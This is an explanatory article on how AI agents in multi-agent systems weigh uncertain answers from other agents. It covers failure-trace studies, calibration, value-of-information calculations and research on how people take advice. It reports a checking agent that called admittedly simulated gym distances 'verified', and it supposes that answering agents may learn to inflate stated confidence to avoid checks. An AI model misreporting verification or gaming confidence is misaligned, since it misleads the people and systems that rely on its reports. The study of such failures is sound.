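# How AI agents should treat uncertain answers from other agents when no person is in the loop

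## What happens when one agent relies on another agent's answer

In an AI agent, a large language model (LLM) works towards a goal over many steps, choosing an action, reading the result and then choosing the next action. The code around the model, called its harness, assembles the model's input, carries out the actions and tracks progress. Many of the actions are tool calls, which are requests to other software such as a search engine, a database or an environment for running code. In a multi-agent system, several agents share one task. Commonly, an orchestrator plans the work and assigns parts of it to subagents, which do those parts and return results. Magentic-One, a general-purpose system of this kind, has an orchestrator and four subagents: one browses the web, one reads local files, one writes code and one works at the command line.

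In a handoff, one agent (the answering agent) passes a result to another (the receiving agent), whatever their places in the hierarchy. An orchestrator receives answers from its subagents, and a subagent depends on what the orchestrator told it about the task. In an ordinary chat, a person reads the answer and can question it, but when no person is in the loop, only the receiving agent reads it before the system acts on it.

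### A recorded failure

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems from start to finish. In one run, the agents had produced a list of gyms with distances. An agent assigned to check the list wrote in its output that the distances were "simulated", meaning they did not come from a map or any other source. It still told the rest of the system that the gyms were verified.

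In 68 of the 95 failed runs (72%), the log contained a message or observation that contradicted the error before the failure occurred. An agent acted on it in only 7. In 41 runs, the contradicting evidence was in an agent's input but the agent never mentioned it, and in 19, including the gym run, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. There were also 14 runs in which an agent only voiced uncertainty, with a phrase like "please verify", and no other agent followed up. Errors also passed down the hierarchy. In 10 runs, a manager agent gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task, so the agents who answered it never received the real question.

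An LLM read and labelled the runs behind these figures under a written protocol, and Wang and colleagues report no human check of its labels. Every run in the sample had failed, so the sample excludes any run in which an agent caught a bad answer and went on to succeed. The percentages therefore describe only failed runs and can't be used to estimate how often agents let an error through.

Most of the runs are also fairly old. They come from Who&When, a collection of 184 annotated failures from 127 systems (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*). Its automatically generated teams ran on a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. Some of the failures had little to do with handoffs. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter cut off the orchestrator, and in 25 of those the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

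In each Who&When log, three human experts had marked the decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Wang and colleagues looked for the point where the wrong information first entered, and in 37 of 88 runs they placed it before the experts' mark. Usually the plan or the list of known facts already contained the wrong assumption, and the step the experts blamed had acted on it. By then, a receiving agent sees the assumption as a premise rather than as a new claim to check.

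### Four things the receiving agent can do

The checking agent in the gym run had four options. It could accept the distances, which it did. It could re-query, either by asking the answering agent where the distances came from or by putting the same question again to that agent or another. It could verify the distances without asking an agent, for instance by looking up the addresses in a map service. Or it could fall back, which means doing without the answer by redoing the work, turning to a different source, stopping with a report that the distances are unknown, or calling a person.

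Which of these makes sense depends on why the answer is uncertain. Suppose a receiving agent asks for the three gyms nearest to an address.

The question may be ambiguous, since "nearest" could mean walking distance or a straight line on the map. The receiving agent can resolve this by asking again and specifying which it means. Repeating the question word for word would only produce another pick between the same two readings. If the model is instead missing a fact, such as a gym that opened after its training data ended, it can answer ten times and never name the gym. A search might find it, and if the search finds nothing, the receiving agent has to fall back. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) makes the same distinction, matching clarifying questions to ambiguous input and document retrieval to gaps in knowledge.

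If the answering agent's source is unreliable, the receiving agent should check a second source. Repeating the call helps if the map service had a momentary fault, but not if a page is out of date. If the answering agent had the right addresses but made a reasoning error when comparing them, the receiving agent can verify the answer by redoing the calculation with a tool. Comparing two answers is a weaker test because, as *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) points out, different lines of reasoning can reach the same conclusion for inconsistent reasons.

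The last kind is random variation between runs. An LLM normally picks its words partly by chance, so the same question can produce a different list of gyms on a different run. Asking the same question again is most useful for this kind. A handful of answers shows how much they vary, and if the LLM gives the right answer more often than any other, the most common answer in the handful is a better guess than any single answer.

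*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent that accepts a confident claim from another agent inherits the uncertainty behind it, often without knowing where that uncertainty came from. Agents whose models share a training history may also agree because they make the same mistakes. The receiving agent then has trouble choosing a response, because the answer usually arrives without a label for its kind of uncertainty. A stated confidence of 60% could mean an ambiguous question, a missing fact or an unreliable source, and these call for different responses.

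### What a confidence score can and cannot tell

A confidence score can still help if it has two properties that are easy to confuse, calibration and discrimination. A score is calibrated if it matches the share of answers that are right, so about 80% of the answers an agent gives at 80% confidence should be correct. A score discriminates well if it ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its average level. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

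Take ten answers, seven right and three wrong, and two agents that attach scores to them.

| | Score on the 7 right answers | Score on the 3 wrong answers | Calibration | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 70% | 70% | perfect | 0.5 |
| Agent B | 95% | 90% | poor | 1.0 |

Agent A's scores exactly match its accuracy on average, but they are useless for identifying which answers are wrong. A receiving agent can use them to expect three mistakes in ten, which may be enough to decide between checking every answer and checking none. Agent B's scores are far too high, especially the 90% it gives each of its three wrong answers, but they perfectly separate the wrong answers from the right ones. A receiving agent that accepts everything above 80% will take all ten of B's answers, including the errors. A threshold of 92% would catch all three errors, but the receiving agent can't determine that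 threshold from the scores alone. It needs a record of B's past scores and whether those answers were correct.

### How errors compound along a chain

A small error rate matters more when one answer becomes the premise of the next. Suppose three agents work in sequence and each is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent and no agent catches one, the chance that all three steps are right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%. Yang and Zhu (2026) use this product as the reliability of a sequential workflow in *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows*, explicitly assuming independent failures. Wang and colleagues calculate that even at 99% per step, the product drops below one half at the 69th step.

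A real chain's success rate differs from the product of its steps' success rates, and the first reason is that errors are seldom independent. Lin and colleagues give a two-step example in which one fair coin decides both steps. Each step is right half the time, so multiplying gives the chain a one-in-four chance of success. If both steps succeed on heads, the chain actually succeeds half the time. If the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the chain never succeeds. An agent that stated 50% confidence at every step would be perfectly calibrated in both cases, even though the product of its scores would be wrong.

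The same reasoning puts limits on the three-step chain's accuracy. If all the errors fall on the same tenth of the tasks, the chain is fully right 90% of the time. If no two errors fall on the same task, 30% of the tasks contain a mistake and the chain is fully right 70% of the time. Dependence between errors can therefore raise the chain's accuracy well above 72.9% but lower it only slightly. The available measurements suggest that it raises accuracy. On ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, Lin and colleagues found that correct steps tended to occur together for both models they tested, and that multiplying average step accuracies understated the chance of an unbroken run of correct steps.

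The calculation also depends on what the 90% measures. If it is each agent's accuracy when every earlier step was right, the product is the exact probability of an error-free chain, even if the agents' errors are related. But that figure doesn't measure how an agent performs after an earlier error. Wang and colleagues cite results for SWE-agent, a coding agent, in which GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Harder tasks may account for part of that gap.

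The second reason is that a chain with a wrong step in it can still end in a right answer. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, point out that an agent may reject, revise or adopt misleading information, and that the layout of the workflow then determines which agents get the result. In the example of three agents at 90%, if the second and third each repair half of the errors they receive, the chain ends in a right answer 83.5% of the time. But agents can also override correct answers, which *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists alongside spreading and correcting errors. If the second and third agents also turn one in ten of the right answers they receive into wrong ones, the figure falls to 72.9%, no better than if they had accepted everything.

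Wang and colleagues use a simple model to show how much the repair rate can matter over a long run. At each step, a run without errors has a 3% chance of picking one up, and a run that contains an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. About one run in ten survives 100 steps if agents never repair errors, compared with about six in ten if they have a 25% chance of repairing an existing error at each step. New errors enter at the same rate in both cases, so the whole difference comes from repair. The parameters are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in a working system.

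### The claim to be tested

An agent that relies on another agent's answer should be judged by whether it becomes less willing to accept the answer as doubt and the stakes increase. Accepting an answer without checking it is sound when the answer is very probably right and an error would matter less than the time and effort of checking. People do not always question what an AI system tells them, so the common intuition that a person would ask again or give a doubtful answer less weight, while an agent would simply proceed, needs evidence about people as well as agents.

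In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a first controlled test of how one agent's message affects another agent's answer. They gave a receiving agent a question and its own evidence, such as retrieved passages or a database schema, and compared its answers with and without a message from an upstream agent. Across five benchmarks and five receiving models, the message turned 297 of 2,667 answers (11.1%) from right to wrong, counting only questions the receiver could reliably solve alone. The count includes questions the upstream agent answered correctly, so the rate for wrong messages alone must be higher. In 77 of 82 reversals they examined, the receiver had copied the upstream agent's wrong answer.

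That is evidence that the receivers weighed the messages poorly, which fits the intuition. It does not support ignoring other agents, because removing the message on questions where the upstream agent was right lowered accuracy by 20.7 to 25.4 percentage points. The experiment also did not test the other half of the claim, that is, whether agents would ask again if they could. The receivers had to give a final answer immediately and could not question the upstream agent.

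## When a second question or a check is worth its cost

Whether a receiving agent should accept an uncertain answer depends on how likely the answer is to be right, how bad a mistake would be, and what else the agent could do. Decision theory combines these into a rule for accepting answers, and the same calculation gives the maximum resources an agent should use to ask again or check.

Suppose an agent has to order a spare part for a machine and asks another agent for the part number. A part that doesn't fit costs 100 dollars in return postage and lost time. The first agent could instead ignore the answer and order a universal part, which is certain to fit but costs 30 dollars more.

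### The acceptance threshold

Let p be the probability that the part number is right, L the loss from acting on a wrong one, and F the cost of the fallback. Acting on a right answer costs nothing extra, so accepting has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L. The fallback costs F in every case. Accepting is therefore the better choice when

(1 − p) × L < F, or equivalently p > 1 − F/L.

With L = 100 and F = 30, the threshold is p = 0.7. If p is 0.8, accepting the suggested part costs 20 on average, while the universal part costs 30. The agent should order the suggested part, even though one such order in five will be wrong.

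The confidence threshold depends on the costs, so no single cut-off suits every task. If a wrong part would halt a production line and cost 1,000, the agent should accept the answer only when p is above 0.97. If a wrong part would cost 25, less than the extra price of the universal part, the agent should order the suggested part however doubtful the answer is.

### What a check can save

Now suppose the receiving agent can look the number up in a compatibility list before ordering. The list flags 90% of wrong part numbers, but it also flags 10% of right ones because some entries are out of date. Out of 100 answers at p = 0.8, the results look like this:

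| | List flags the number | List passes the number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Answer is wrong | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

Bayes' rule gives the new probability in each column. Only 8 of the 26 flagged answers are right, so a flag lowers p from 0.8 to about 0.31. Accepting a flagged answer would cost 69.2 on average, and the agent should order the universal part for 30 instead. Of the 74 answers that pass, 72 are right, which raises p to about 0.97. Accepting one of those costs only 2.7 on average. The expected loss with the check is

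0.26 × 30 + 0.74 × 2.7 = 7.8 + 2.0 = 9.8.

The check lowers the expected loss from 20 to 9.8, so its value of information is 10.2. The agent should use the list if the lookup fee and the loss from the delay add up to less than that. A perfect check would send exactly the 20 wrong answers to the fallback, for an expected loss of 6, so no check can be worth more than 14 in this example.

In a 1966 paper reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984), Ronald Howard worked out the value of information for a company bidding on a contract. The company is unsure of its own cost, which could be anything from 0 to 1, and of the lowest rival bid, which could be anything from 0 to 2. Howard imagined a clairvoyant who could reveal either number, and used the value of that perfect information as an upper limit on what any real investigation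 is worth. Learning the rival's bid was worth 27 times as much as learning the cost, although its range was only twice as wide. Knowing the rival's bid lets the company control whether it wins the contract, while knowing its own cost only protects it from winning an unprofitable one. The two facts together were worth slightly more than the sum of their separate values, so an agent can't always value two checks separately and add up the results.

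A valuable check can still do harm in a particular case. In 18 of 100 cases, the compatibility list stops a wrong order and saves 70, the difference in cost between a wrong part and the universal one. In 8 cases, it makes the agent spend 30 on a universal part when the suggested part would have fitted. In the other 74, the agent does what it would have done anyway. The average saving is 0.18 × 70 − 0.08 × 30, again 10.2. Howard found the same pattern in a 1967 follow-up, where even perfect knowledge of the company's cost was useless 19 times in 32 and left the company worse off 7 times in 32. So if an agent's log has a check changing nothing most of the time, that is poor evidence that the check was a waste.

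A check becomes worthless when none of its possible results would change what the agent does. Suppose the universal part costs 80 more instead of 30. A flag still lowers p to 0.31, but the expected loss from accepting a flagged answer is 69.2, which is now less than the 80 for the universal part. The agent should order the suggested part whether or not the list flags it, so it has no reason to check the list. If it checked anyway and ordered the universal part after every flag, its expected loss would rise from 20 to 22.8.

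*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) includes cases like this among 324 decision problems built to test language models against an exact standard. In 74 of the problems, an agent can pay to test one of two partners before the work starts. Testing is the best first move in 42 of them. In 17 of the other 32, neither test would lower later losses, so even a free one would not help. In another problem, a test is informative but costs 0.30 and lowers later losses by only 0.046, so buying it raises the expected total from 10.009 to 10.262.

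The value of the compatibility list also depends on how doubtful the answer was to begin with:

| p before the check | Lowest expected loss without it | Expected loss with it | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 (accept) | 1 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 5 (accept) | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 10 (accept) | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| 0.8 | 20 (accept) | 9.8 | 10.2 |
| 0.7 | 30 (either) | 13.2 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 30 (fall back) | 20 | 10 |
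| 0.2 | 30 (fall back) | 30 | 0 |

The check is worth most at the acceptance threshold of 0.7, where the agent has no reason to prefer either action. It is worth less at 0.5, even though the agent is most uncertain about the answer there. At 0.2, the answer is so doubtful that the agent should order the universal part even if the number passes the check against the list.

### Asking the same question again

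Instead of using the list, the receiving agent could ask for the part number again. The second answer is evidence about the first, and its strength depends on r, the chance that a right answer is repeated, and w, the chance that a wrong answer is repeated.

Suppose r is 90% and w is 30%. At p = 0.8, the two answers agree on the right number in 72 of 100 cases and on a wrong number in 6. After agreement, the probability that the answer is right is 72/78, or 92.3%. The answers differ in the other 22 cases, and the first answer is right in 8 of those, or 36.4%. The second answer can then be right at most 63.6% of the time. Neither answer reaches the threshold of 70%, so the agent should fall back when they disagree. The expected loss is

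0.06 × 100 + 0.22 × 30 = 6 + 6.6 = 12.6,

which makes the second question worth 7.4.

If wrong answers also repeat 90% of the time, the two answers agree in 90 of 100 cases, and the answer is right in 72 of those 90. That is 80%, the same as before the second question. The first answer is also 80% likely to be right when the two disagree. The second question therefore doesn't help the agent judge whether the first answer is right, and using its fallback whenever the answers disagree would raise its expected loss from 20 to 21.

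Agreement multiplies the odds that the answer is right by r/w. In the first case, r/w is 3, so odds of 4 to 1 become 12 to 1. In the second, r/w is 1 and the odds don't change. Agreement supports an answer only to the extent that right answers repeat more often than wrong ones. If wrong answers repeat more often, perhaps because the answering agent is copying from one faulty page, agreement is a reason to trust the answer less.

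The table keeps r at 90% and varies w:

| How often wrong answers repeat (w) | Chance the answer is right after agreement | Chance the first answer is right after disagreement | Value of asking again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97.3% | 30.8% | 10.2 |
| 30% | 92.3% | 36.4% | 7.4 |
| 60% | 85.7% | 50% | 3.2 |
| 85% | 80.9% | 72.7% | 0 |
| 90% | 80% | 80% | 0 |

At w = 10%, asking again is exactly as good as the compatibility list, because disagreement marks the same shares of right and wrong answers as the flags did. When w is above about 83%, asking again has no value, because the agent would accept the answer either way. At 85%, for example, agreement is still weak evidence for the answer, but disagreement no longer brings the answer below the acceptance threshold.

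The value of w depends largely on the kind of uncertainty behind the answer. It is low when answers vary randomly between runs, and can be very high when a fact is missing. Asking a different agent helps only if that agent makes different mistakes.

Yang and Zhu use a common formula for the benefit of a second agent. If two agents work on the same input and the pair succeeds when at least one is right, the pair's reliability is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), where a and b are the agents' separate chances of being right. Two agents at 80% would reach 96%. This assumes that their errors are independent; if both fail on the same questions, the pair stays at 80%. The formula also assumes some way to pick the right answer when only one agent has it. With independent errors, only one of the two is right in 32 of 100 cases, and a receiving agent that sees two different part numbers can't tell which is correct.

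Repeat rates measured from pairs of answers, such as w, are not enough to decide how many times to ask, because they describe only one repetition. Suppose each repetition is independent, with right answers repeating 90% of the time and wrong ones 30%. If the second and third answers both match the first, the probability that it is right rises to 97.3%. Now suppose that 30% of the wrong answers come from an outdated catalogue page and repeat every time, while the other 70% never repeat. A matching second answer still gives 92.3%, but a matching third answer lowers the probability slightly, to 91.5%. The second answer has already ruled out every error that asking again can detect, and the remaining errors will repeat however many times the question is asked.

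### When the stated confidence is wrong

So far we have assumed that the receiving agent knows p. In practice, it may have only the answering agent's stated confidence. Suppose the answering agent is right only 60% of the time when it reports 0.9. The receiving agent calculates an expected loss of 10 and accepts the answer. The real expected loss is 40, more than the 30 that the universal part would have cost.

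The inflated score also makes the check look less useful than it is. At p = 0.9, checking the compatibility list appears to be worth 3.6. If a lookup costs 4, the agent will skip it and lose 40 on average. The lookup would have cut the expected loss to 16.6, or 20.6 including the fee. Overconfidence therefore does the most harm when the receiving agent uses the same score to decide whether to check.

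A confidence score can be right on average and still lead to avoidable losses. Suppose every answer comes with a confidence of 0.8, and 80% of the answers are right. Half of the questions are of a type the answering agent always gets right, and the other half are of a type it gets right 60% of the time. The receiving agent can't tell the two types apart, so it accepts every answer and loses 20 per answer on average. If the score separated the two types, the receiving agent could accept the first type without loss and use the fallback for the second, which would reduce the average loss to 15. The better score would therefore save 5 per answer, and the value of a check is calculated the same way.

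### Several decisions in a row

After asking a second question, an agent can still check the compatibility list. Suppose the question costs 1 and checking the list costs 4. The total cost is 13.8 if the agent uses only the list and 13.6 if it uses only the second question. To find out whether combining them is better, the agent has to work out what it would do after each possible second answer.

A lookup would save another 2.1 on average if the answers agree, which is less than it costs, and about 5.4 if they disagree, which is more. The best plan is to ask again and look the number up only if the answers disagree, for a total expected cost of 13.3. This assumes that the list is equally good at catching errors that repeat and errors that don't.

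The same backward reasoning works for any number of steps. Chu and Huang write it as a recursion:

Q(h, a) = expected cost of a now + Σ P(o | h, a) × V(h, a, o).

Here h is the agent's history of actions and observations, a is a possible next action, and o is an observation that could follow. V is the lowest Q among the actions available at that point, and it is zero once the task is over. The sum weights the cost of each possible future by its probability. The agent calculates backward from the last decision to the present one, where it chooses the action with the lowest Q.

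Problems of this kind are called partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs, because the agent acts without seeing the full state of the world. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes how such an agent can replace its history with a belief state, a list of the probabilities of each possible state of the world. The agent updates this list by Bayes' rule after each action and observation. Keeping only the most likely state is not always enough. A receiving agent that remembers the part number but forgets that it had a 20% chance of being wrong has lost the information it needs to decide later whether to check it.

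Kaelbling and colleagues also don't separate actions that get work done from actions that gather information, since most actions do some of both. Delegating a job, for example, shows how good the partner is at it. Chu and Huang work through a case with three jobs: a small job of type X, a job of type Y and a larger job of type X. For each type, the partner is either strong, with a 90% success rate, or weak, with a 30% rate, and at the start it has a 70% chance of being strong. Delegating is free, but failures on the three jobs cost 4, 8 and 12, respectively. The agent can instead use a backup, at a cost of 1.8, 2.6 or 3.5, which guarantees the job but reveals nothing about the partner. After the first job, there is a 40% chance that a software change resets the partner's ability at X, in which case it is equally likely to be strong or weak.

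If the agent delegates the first job and the partner succeeds, the chance that the partner is strong at X rises to 87.5%. Allowing for the possible software change lowers that to 72.5%, which gives the partner a 73.5% chance of succeeding at the last job. The expected loss from delegating that job is then 3.18, less than the backup fee of 3.5, so the agent should delegate it. If the partner fails the first job, the expected loss from delegating the last one is 5.88, so the agent should buy the backup. The partner's result at Y doesn't change either decision, because ability at Y is independent of ability at X.

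Delegating the first job gives a total expected cost of 6.63, compared with 7.54 for buying the backup. Of the 0.91 difference, 0.68 is saved immediately, because delegating the first job costs 1.12 on average and the backup costs 1.8. The other 0.23 comes from what the agent learns from the first job's result. Without that result, it would have to buy the backup for the last job in every case.

An action that costs more now can be worth taking for what the agent learns from it. The best first action is of this kind in 15 of the 50 problems in which Chu and Huang have an agent work repeatedly with the same partners. In one of them, an agent can reserve the routes that two advisers recommend, at an expected cost of 1.837, or rely on one adviser, at 1.860. Reserving both routes protects the task if one adviser is wrong, but the agent then learns only whether at least one route worked, so it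 may not know which adviser to trust next time. Relying on one adviser shows whether that adviser was right. Over all three rounds, the total cost is 8.68 if the agent starts by relying on one adviser and 9.28 if it starts by reserving both routes.

How often an agent should repeat a question also depends on how reliable each answer is. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with an agent in front of two doors, one hiding a reward of 10 and the other a tiger that carries a penalty of 100. The agent can listen for the tiger at a penalty of 1, and hears it behind the correct door 85% of the time. The best policy is to keep listening until it has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other. If it hears correctly only 65% of the time, it needs a lead of five. Errors in this problem are independent, so repeated listening eventually locates the tiger. Repeated questions to another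 agent may never produce the right answer if that agent keeps making the same error.

An agent that follows a fixed routine, such as always checking the first answer and accepting the rest, ignores what it learns along the way. In 277 of Chu and Huang's 324 problems, the best policy that responds to feedback has a lower expected cost than the best fixed sequence of actions. But they designed the problems to involve such choices, so the share does not show how often adapting would help in a working system.

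### Where the numbers come from

All these calculations start from known probabilities and costs. Kaelbling and colleagues assume a complete and correct model of the world, and Chu and Huang supply one by specifying the partner's success rates and the cost of every action in the task. A deployed receiving agent has to estimate these probabilities and costs.

Estimating p requires a record of how often similar answers turned out to be right. The repeat rates are harder to estimate, because w can be measured only from answers already known to be wrong, and it may vary by type of question. The same is true of a check's error rates. If the compatibility list caught only half of the wrong part numbers, its value would drop from 10.2 to 4.6. A checking agent that runs on the same model as the answering agent could easily miss errors that both tend to make.

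The answering agent may also change its behaviour if its answers are checked. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* extends the theory to cases where gathering information changes what competitors do, so the state of the world depends on the decision maker's actions. Something similar could happen without rivalry. If a system rewards an answering agent for answers that pass without a check, and the receiving agent checks only those below 80% confidence, the answering agent may learn to report more than 80%. The record of its accuracy at each confidence level would then be out of date.

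Expected loss also treats a 1% chance of losing 10,000 as equal to a certain loss of 100. Howard noted that this suits only decision makers who are indifferent to risk, and that few are. A company might reasonably pay more for a check than it saves on average if the check rules out a ruinous mistake.

The calculation takes effort too. Chu and Huang could find exact solutions because each of their problems has only three decisions, yet the full set of problems contains 10,652 decision points. An agent on a long run can't list every possible message and response in this way. In a 1968 paper in Howard and Matheson's collection, James Matheson applied the same theory to analysis itself. He treated a computation as information worth obtaining only if it improves the decision enough to justify the effort.

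For a single handoff, a rough estimate of p is often good enough. If a lookup costs 4, checking the compatibility list is the best of the three options for any p between about 0.32 and 0.89, so the agent should do it whether p is 0.6 or 0.8. It should accept the answer without a lookup if p is above that range and fall back without one if p is below it.

The loss L can matter more because it can vary widely. With p at 0.8 and the same lookup price, the agent should accept the part number if a wrong part costs less than about 66, use the list if it costs between 66 and 910, and order the universal part straight away if it costs more. The answering agent usually can't supply L because it doesn't know what the receiving agent will do with the part number. If the receiving agent is itself a subagent that only has an instruction to order a part, it may not know whether a wrong order would cost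 20 or 2,000.

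## How people treat uncertain answers from AI

A person reading an answer in a chat window rarely knows the probabilities and costs in these calculations either. People commonly assume that the person would still ask again or give a doubtful answer less weight. Logs of real conversations show how often people visibly question an answer, and experiments measure how much weight people give to advice.

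### Checking in real conversations

Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (2026) found that users questioned the model's reasoning in 15.8% of conversations and checked facts in 8.7%, while they built on earlier replies in 85.7%. An LLM marked 11 behaviours, taken as signs of skilled use, as present or absent in 9,830 conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The conversations were from one week in January 2026, though a footnote gives the year as 2025. A filter had removed greetings, one-word exchanges, test messages and small talk, leaving conversations with several turns on each side.

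The 85.7% counts conversations with what Anthropic calls iteration and refinement, where the user keeps working on a reply instead of taking it and moving to a new task. Users can do this without doubting the reply, as when someone asks for a shorter version of an email but believes every word of it. Users were 5.6 times as likely to question the model's reasoning in conversations with iteration as in those without. Given the overall rate of 15.8%, this means users questioned the reasoning in about 18% of conversations with iteration and 3% of those without, so roughly four in five conversations with iteration contain no visible questioning.

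Claude produced an artifact, such as a document, an app or a piece of code, in 12.3% of the conversations. Fact checks were 3.7 percentage points less common in these conversations than in the others (about 5.5% compared with about 9.2%), and questioning was 3.1 points less common. Anthropic suggests that people may question an output less when it looks finished, or that accuracy may matter less in a page layout than in a legal analysis. Users may also have checked the output outside the conversation, by running the code or showing the document to a colleague, which would not appear in the log.

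The logs also don't record when a user silently compares an answer with what they already know, so the real rate of checking is probably higher than 8.7%, but the logs can't show how much higher. Anthropic reports no human check of the labels, and expects that its users that week were more comfortable with AI than the general population.

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 368,644 user replies to AI claims or recommendations that could in principle be checked. The replies came from two large collections of chat logs, one of conversations that people had shared publicly and one of ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to release. An LLM labelled each reply as checking if the user asked for a source or confirmation, as challenging if the user disputed the answer or offered a different one, and otherwise as accepting. Checks and challenges together made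 up 28.7% of the replies.

That is more than Anthropic found, even though a single reply gives a user less opportunity to object than a whole conversation. The definitions probably explain part of the difference, since Biswas and Lin count any correction as a challenge. A human reviewer agreed with 89% of the LLM's checking labels and 92% of its challenging labels in samples of 200 each, but Biswas and Lin did not measure how many checks it missed.

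The rate also varied widely between conversations. Among conversations with at least five such replies, users in the most sceptical tenth checked or challenged the answer at least 70.6% of the time. Conversations about technical help or finding information were more likely to be in that tenth than conversations about writing.

Users checked hedged answers only slightly more often than unhedged ones. After adjustment for topic, length, model and several other features, the ratio of checks to acceptances was 10% higher when the answer contained a hedge. For example, if users made ten checks for every 70 unhedged answers they accepted, they would make eleven for every 70 hedged answers they accepted. The ratio of challenges to acceptances was 4% higher for hedged answers. These are correlations, and models may hedge more on questions that people would have checked anyway.

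### How much weight people give to advice

Psychologists measure the weight people give to advice with the judge-advisor experiment. A participant (the judge) makes an estimate, sees another person's estimate and then gives a final one. The weight of advice is the share of the distance that the judge moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the judge adopted it completely. Suppose a judge first dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905 and an adviser says 1830. If the judge's final answer is 1885, the judge has moved 20 of the 75 years between the two dates, for a weight of 0.27.

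In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) measured the same average weight for advice among 30 students who estimated the dates of 15 historical events. The advice came from other students, whose estimates were about as accurate as the participants' own, and participants earned a bonus for each estimate with a smaller error than average. Equal weighting would have been reasonable, but 28 of the 30 gave the advice less than half the weight on average. Yaniv calculated from the true dates that the best weight for the advice would have averaged 0.44.

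Yaniv attributes the gap to judges knowing the reasons for their own estimates but not for the adviser's, which makes their own seem better supported. Consistent with this, the more knowledgeable half of the judges gave advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the rest. Despite this bias, advice reduced the average error from 56.2 to 44.8 years, and Yaniv estimated that raising every weight by 0.17 would have reduced it only slightly further.

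In another of his experiments, the computer generated advice by adding or subtracting years from the judge's first estimate, so half of the advice pointed towards the true date and half away from it. Judges received no feedback, yet on average they gave more weight to advice that pointed towards the true date. The more knowledgeable judges gave advice about 43 years away from their own estimate a weight of 0.33 if it pointed towards the true date and 0.23 if it pointed away. They presumably remembered something that fitted the better advice.

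*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 data sets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39, meaning that people moved 39% of the way from their own estimate towards the adviser's. The weight was 0.48 for advisers described as high quality, 0.37 for those described neutrally and 0.32 for those described as low quality. People therefore take an adviser's reputation into account, but they still move about a third of the way towards advice from a source described as low quality. The meta-analysis also found signs that studies with low weights were missing from the literature, so the true average may be somewhat lower.

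These findings all concern people who had committed to their own estimate before seeing a number with no explanation. A person who asks an AI system a question often has no estimate to defend, and the answer comes with an explanation.

### When the adviser can argue

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss questions with a language model. In the first of four experiments, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could, whether or not it was true. In the first four conversations, the assigned answer was always right for one group of students, right half the time for a second and always wrong for a third. After each conversation,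 the student answered again and then learned the correct answer.

In the fifth conversation, the model always argued against the student's first answer to a question the student had been unsure about. Among students who had seen the model give four right answers, 95% switched to its answer, compared with 80% after a mixed record and 61% after four wrong answers. If students this unsure had switched at random, about 40% would have switched. With only two options, an adviser who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right, so a student who relied on the record of four wrong answers would have kept their own answer.

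Those results depended on the feedback. Jones and colleagues report that with feedback, participants followed consistently right models 67% of the time and consistently wrong ones 21%. Without feedback, participants could not tell from the arguments which models were reliable, and they followed the wrong ones 48% of the time and the right ones 38%.

The conversations also made people more certain without making them more accurate. On the final question of the first experiment, average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. In the fourth experiment, participants relied on LLM advisers 83% of the time and on human advisers 65% of the time.

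These rates are probably near the upper end of what happens in ordinary use. The researchers chose questions that people tend to get wrong, and a normal assistant isn't told to deceive. But Yaniv's judges recognised better advice partly because they knew something about the dates, and people often consult an AI system about things they don't know.

### Voiced doubt and the effort of checking

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested two kinds of warning on people given LLM advice that was right half the time. Participants mostly adopted the advice, whether they saw a disclaimer about relying on the model, saw its uncertain passages highlighted, or saw neither. Few final answers were compromises between a participant's first answer and the advice.

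*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) describes an experiment that added information about risks to an LLM's answers on health. Participants' trust in the model fell, but their confidence in their own decisions about whether to rely on it stayed high.

Some forms of warning can also backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes a large experiment in which people saw uncertainty marked for individual words, for relations within an answer or for the answer as a whole. Marking individual words made people agree with the AI more often. Marking relations did not, but it made people click fewer links and run fewer web searches. These people also reported relying more on the AI, including its uncertainty information, so they may have used the display in place of the checks it was supposed to prompt.

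A receiving agent could also mistake a confidence score for an independent check on the answer when both come from the same source.

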